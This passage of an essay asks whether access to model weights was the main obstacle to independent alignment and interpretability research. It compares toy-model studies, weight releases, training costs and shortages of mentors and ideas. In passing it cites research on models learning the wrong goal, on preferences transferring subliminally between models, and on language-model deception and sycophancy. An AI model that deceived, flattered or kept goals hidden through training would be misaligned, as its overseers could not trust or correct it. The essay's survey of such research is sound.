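| Toy result | Assumption behind it | Does it hold in large models? | Prediction that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents learn the wrong goal | Two goals earn the same reward throughout training | Probably often | Adding a few cases that separate the goals should help |
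| Students learn subliminally | Student and teacher start from the same weights | Yes, if both come from the same base model | Unrelated models should transfer little |
| Features form pentagons and other regular shapes | Features are independent and equally important | No, related words occur together | Features of real text should form the same shapes |
| Induction heads do most in-context learning | Gains from a longer context also measure few-shot learning | No, the two come apart | Removing induction heads should ruin few-shot learning |

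The second prediction held for preferences such as liking owls. The last prediction failed in larger models, and the failure was clear because Olsson and colleagues had defined induction heads and in-context learning precisely enough for others to test the claim. The pentagons would have looked doubtful even before anyone studied real text, because the toy data left out the connections between words.

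Brown and Young's result about early goals has not yet had such a test. It depends on training an agent on one goal and then another, and developers also train language models in stages with different objectives. If the result holds for language models, a preference learned in an early stage should survive later training that never rewards it. Researchers could check this by training a small released model on two goals in succession and then giving it choices between them.

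## Was access to model weights the main obstacle to alignment research?

Extending Brown and Young's result to a language model would require a pretrained model. Few alignment researchers could afford to train one themselves, so most would need access to someone else's weights. For other studies, such access is helpful but not necessary. Suresh and colleagues, for example, could have run their typo experiment on a small story-writing model alone, but repeating it on Llama made the result more convincing.

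Access to model weights was the main obstacle only if many worthwhile studies lacked only the weights. A study also needs computing power, software, an idea, and someone with the time and skill to carry it out. A researcher who has no method for analysing the weights still cannot do the study once they are published.

### Studies and releases since 2019

OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019 and held back the larger ones for fear of misuse. By August, five organisations had told OpenAI they had replicated the full model, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI published the weights of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019).

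OpenAI did not release GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter successor to GPT-2. Developers could only send it text through an online interface, or API (InfoQ, 2021). EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, set out to build open alternatives. It trained the first, GPT-Neo, on idle Google processors and released it on 22 March 2021 (VentureBeat). A cloud company donated the processors for a later model, GPT-NeoX-20B. It was about a ninth the size of GPT-3 but, to EleutherAI's knowledge, the largest public model of its kind (EleutherAI, 2022).

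Small-model studies appeared throughout this period. One of the less well-known, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022), found that a toy network can have many more single-feature neurons without a higher loss, depending on which solution training reaches.

| Date | Study or release | Who | Model size | Outside weights needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Nov 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 124 million to 1.5 billion | Release |
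| Mar 2021 | GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | Release |
| Mid-2021 | GPT-J | EleutherAI | 6 billion | Release |
| Dec 2021 | Elhage and colleagues, attention-only models | Anthropic | 0–2 layers | No |
| Jan 2022 | Power and colleagues, grokking | OpenAI | 2 layers | No |
| Feb 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | Release |
| Mar 2022 | Olsson and colleagues, induction heads | Anthropic | 1–6 layers, plus six models of up to 13 billion | No, used its own |
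| Aug 2022 | Nanda and colleagues, modular addition (first write-up) | Independent; later also Berkeley | 226,000 | No |
| Sep 2022 | Elhage and colleagues, superposition | Anthropic, Harvard | 4 to about 12,000 | No |
| Oct 2022 | Li and colleagues, Othello-GPT | Harvard, MIT, Northeastern | 25 million | No |
| Nov 2022 | Jermyn and colleagues, readable neurons | Independent, Anthropic, MIRI | Toy networks | No |
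| Feb 2023 | LLaMA, for approved researchers | Meta | 7–65 billion | Release |
| Apr 2023 | Pythia | EleutherAI | 70 million to 12 billion | Release |
| Jul 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | 7–70 billion | Release |
| Oct 2023 | Bricken and colleagues, dictionary learning | Anthropic | 1 layer | No |
| Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta | 8–405 billion | Release |
| Jul 2025 | Olah and colleagues, interference weights | Anthropic | 2,100 | No |
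| Jan 2026 | AlgZoo | Alignment Research Center | 8–1,408 | No |
| Aug 2026 | Turner and colleagues, interference weights | Anthropic | 2.9 million | No |

The last column is of little help with this question, because a study that trains its own models doesn't need anyone else's. The affiliations are more informative, since seven of the eleven studies came from Anthropic or OpenAI, whose researchers could have examined the internals of much larger models.

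### Choosing tiny models with large ones to hand

Anthropic had a 13-billion-parameter model by early 2022, but Elhage and colleagues chose to begin with transformers of two layers or fewer, and the company's researchers kept returning to small networks. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) used them to study what happens when a network overfits a limited dataset. Anthropic was still publishing research on toy models in 2025 and 2026, when it had Claude to study.

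This is good evidence that access to a large model doesn't remove the need for small ones, but weaker evidence that large models were unnecessary. Elhage and colleagues say that experiments on large models informed their framework, even though all their examples are small models. Olsson and colleagues could look for induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model only because their employer had trained one.

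Nanda's work on grokking did not depend on a company or anyone else supplying a trained model. When the first results came out, Nanda wrote in *Interlude* of having left Anthropic a few months earlier and "poking around at some independent research". The full paper lists Nanda, Lieberum and Smith as independent researchers, and Chan and Steinhardt at the University of California, Berkeley. But Nanda had already worked on both of Anthropic's transformer papers and knew how to reverse-engineer a network. A newcomer with the same laptop would have lacked that experience, and access to model weights would not have provided it.

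### The price of a training run

The modular-addition network is small enough to count by hand. It has a 128-dimensional residual stream, three input positions and 114 input tokens (the numbers 0 to 112 and an equals sign). Leaving out biases, its parameters are:

- Token embeddings: 114 × 128 = 14,592
- Position embeddings: 3 × 128 = 384
- Attention, with four matrices: 4 × 128 × 128 = 65,536
- MLP layer: 2 × 128 × 512 = 131,072
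- Output weights for 113 answers: 113 × 128 = 14,464

The modular addition model has 226,048 weights. The rerun described in *Grokking on modular addition* took about 21 minutes on an L4, a modest data-centre GPU, or roughly three hours on an ordinary CPU. Allen-Zhu's figures for large training runs imply about $2.50 per GPU-hour. Even at that rate, which is for faster hardware, 21 minutes would cost less than a dollar.

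The network's representation of numbers stopped changing after epoch 15,000 of 40,000, so about eight minutes of training would have been enough. Training took little compute, so it was also easy to repeat. Comparing runs showed that fixing the random seed did not guarantee the same result. An earlier run with the same code, settings and seed had learned five frequencies instead of four, because tiny rounding differences on the processor had grown over thousands of steps.

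The superposition networks are even smaller. One with 20 features and 5 dimensions has 120 parameters, and Gordon's *Toy Model of Superposition* provides a web page with a button that trains it.

For larger models, a common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A two-layer attention-only language model like Anthropic's, with 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000, uses roughly 43 million weights on each token. Training it on 10 billion tokens would take around 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about seven hours at 100 trillion operations per second. These estimates are rough, but the differences between them are enormous:

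| Model | Operations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, 226,000 parameters | 6 × 10¹⁴ | Under $1 |
| Two-layer attention-only language model | 3 × 10¹⁸ | $20 |
| 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 5 × 10²² | $100,000 |
| Leading model of 2025 | – | Hundreds of millions of dollars |

The last figure comes from *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. According to the article, such a run needs more than 100,000 GPUs and a team of expensive engineers.

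Releasing a model's weights in effect saves other researchers the computing power needed to train it. The organisations that replicated GPT-2 did not need OpenAI's weights because they could pay to train their own copy. For a model of that size, lacking access to the weights is nearly the same problem as lacking compute. The two problems differ only for models so expensive that hardly anyone could train a substitute.

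### Had private research left independents behind?

In January 2023, Roman Leventov asked on the forum LessWrong whether private research at AI companies had made independent safety research ineffective. Leventov worried that if companies stopped publishing new designs and results about scale, outsiders would study outdated models, and their findings might not apply to current ones. Leventov also worried that companies might keep their safety research private, leaving outsiders to repeat it unknowingly.

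Leventov anticipated the objection that toy models still had plenty to teach and that the details of a transformer might not matter much, and answered it with an Anthropic study in which a fairly small design change greatly affected how readable the neurons were. Leventov concluded that most of what independent researchers could safely do alone was ineffective, and proposed that one or more safety labs let outsiders into a shared private space under confidentiality agreements.

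Adam Jermyn disagreed, seeing "tons of low-hanging fruit in toy model interpretability" and expecting some of the lessons to generalise. Researchers could also use toy models to study directly some of the questions Jermyn found most exciting, such as how networks trade interference against the number of features they store.

Jermyn had done this kind of work as an independent researcher, which showed that it was possible. It is harder to say whether it was effective. Training for readable neurons worked in the toy networks, but when Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who by then included Jermyn, tried to remove superposition from a language model, the neurons remained hard to read. They needed a language model to find this out, but a one-layer model that they trained themselves was enough.

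Toy models address Leventov's first worry better than the second. Researchers can avoid depending on an outdated model by training a small network, but they can't learn from that network what a company has already discovered. Releasing weights wouldn't solve that problem either. The outsiders Leventov described mainly lacked knowledge, and a company could publish its safety findings without releasing a model.

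Leventov's proposal built on an earlier one by a forum user called porby, who had contacted individual researchers about sharing private work. By porby's account, the scheme did not seem to solve a problem that any of them was having. This is weak evidence about what researchers thought they lacked, because porby was asking informally about sharing research and did not survey them about access to weights.

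### Ideas, mentors, software and time

Anyone can get all the weights of the 432-parameter network in AlgZoo, so it is a good test of whether access is the main obstacle. Researchers still can't explain the network because they lack a method for doing so.

A missing idea held up work on Othello-GPT for a shorter time. Li and colleagues had complete access to the network but missed its linear representation of the board. In a comment published with the superposition paper by Elhage and colleagues, Nanda explains that Chris Olah had suspected that a linear representation existed, despite the evidence at the time, and that Nanda reached the same idea independently.

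Researchers outside Anthropic also built on its ideas without access to its model weights. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, at Conjecture, read the superposition paper and tested whether a sparse autoencoder could undo superposition. They generated data from features they had chosen, and the autoencoder recovered those features almost exactly. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive, perhaps because the autoencoders were too small or needed more training. Bricken and colleagues made the method work on a language model the following year.

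Skills are harder to pass on than ideas. *Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024) describes how Balcells and another participant at the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers, reproduced Nanda and colleagues' results. They had just worked through most of ARENA, a free course in alignment research, and used its materials as a guide. The project still felt like a step up in difficulty, even though training the network was the easy part and the course had already shown them where to look inside it.

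Demand for mentoring has outgrown supply. The publication Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about 20-fold in three years, and that its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Some of those applicants would presumably do useful work if someone had time to supervise them, though it's unclear from these figures how many.

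Researchers also needed software to study a large model once they had its weights. The contributors' notes to Elhage and colleagues' 2021 paper describe Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool for reading activations from models of any size, as the crucial software behind the analysis. Anthropic published a description of Garcon and released a separate visualisation library. Nanda later wrote TransformerLens, an open library that does a similar job for released models. Until such tools existed, outsiders who downloaded a model had to do a good deal of programming before they could start their research.

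AI agents have mainly increased the supply of programming and researchers' time. In *J-space, open models*, a researcher called Elie describes reading an Anthropic paper about directions in a model's middle layers that steer what it says. Elie was not an expert but had some questions. Claude Fable suggested more, then ran six experiments almost autonomously on a computing cluster. Elie would otherwise "never have had the time to run those experiments".

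One experiment measured how long a small change to the activations continues to affect later output. In 128-token passages, the effect in a middle layer of a Qwen model was still 56% as strong at a distance of 96 tokens as at 12. In 4,096-token passages, the figure fell to 26%, so the short passages had made the effect look more lasting than it was. Elie warns that an expert might still find fault with the experimental design. Chen and colleagues' agents had a program to score their attempts, but Elie's questions had no such score, so someone had to judge whether the experiments were worth running.

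If agents keep making experiments cheaper, shortages that used to matter less will start to limit research. These include judgement about what to test and access to model weights, which agents need to experiment on a model's internals.

### Studies that had to wait for a model

Elie's experiments also show where access does limit research. Anthropic's original study used a single closed family of models. Outsiders could study how the same structure forms and scales only in other models, and their findings may not apply to Claude. Similarly, only Anthropic could do dictionary learning on Claude 3 Sonnet. By the time Templeton and colleagues published that work in May 2024, researchers elsewhere knew the method and had an obvious reason to try it on a commercial model, but they lacked the weights and enough computing power to train a dictionary of 34 million features.

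When EleutherAI's researchers released GPT-NeoX-20B, they argued that smaller models can't be used to study many of the most interesting abilities of language models, because those abilities appear only above a certain size. They also argued that keeping weights private does too little to prevent misuse and mainly limits people who want to probe the models.

An API removes part of the problem, since it lets anyone observe a large model's behaviour. Cloud and colleagues, for example, used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to show that GPT-4.1 models pass on a preference for owls. To work out why, Blank and colleagues had to control which weights changed and how the optimiser changed them, so they used models with released weights.

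The small networks that combine permutations show more clearly why queries are not enough. The two rival explanations of how they work can predict identical outputs, so more queries would never distinguish between them. The same limit applies to people who can only send prompts to a commercial language model, which is the position Barez and colleagues describe.

Other studies need a capable model even to observe the behaviour they examine. An independent researcher in 2018 could not have done Chen and colleagues' study of deception, sycophancy and other failures, however good the idea.

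### How long did feasible work wait?

If access had been the main obstacle, research should have followed soon after each release. The delays are often long:

| Work | What it needed | Available from | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing induction heads | A small transformer, or GPT-2 | 2019 at the latest | December 2021 |
| Demonstrating superposition | A network with a few weights and a ReLU | Long before 2019 | September 2022 |
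| Explaining a network that grokked | Power and colleagues' task | January 2022 | August 2022 |
| Tracing how GPT-J adds | GPT-J's weights | Mid-2021 | 2025 |
| Circuit tracing in GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Small's weights | February 2019 | 2025 |

The last case had the longest gap between a model's public release and the research. Goodfire trained transcoders with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small to repeat Anthropic's circuit tracing. The weights were six years old, but Anthropic had only just published the method. With grokking, an explanation followed within seven months of a striking result that anyone could reproduce. Both cases suggest that the work began with a good question or a new method, and that weights had been available well before.

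Some feasible work went undone for reasons other than access. The clearest example is work on toy models, which needed neither outside weights nor much money. Some questions about released models also went unstudied for such reasons, which is harder to reconcile with the view that lack of access to weights was the main obstacle.

But "feasible" is a judgement made in hindsight. Induction heads became interesting because large models had turned out to be good at in-context learning. GPT-3, the best-known example, was closed, but Anthropic's researchers could look inside similar models while they were deciding what to study. Outsiders may have missed the same ideas partly because they had no such model to examine. If so, restricted access contributed to the shortage of ideas.

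Published studies can't show how much research closed weights prevented, because people without access to a large model choose projects that don't need one and don't write up the projects they dropped. Comparing the amount of research before and after a release such as LLaMA would not isolate the release's effect, because interest in AI, funding and the number of researchers were also rising quickly.

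The careers of the independent researchers are just as ambiguous as evidence. Jermyn went to Anthropic, and the podcast AXRP (2023) introduced Nanda as about to join DeepMind. Both had done influential work without a company's models before they joined companies that had them. They may have moved for access to those models, for colleagues, or for a salary.
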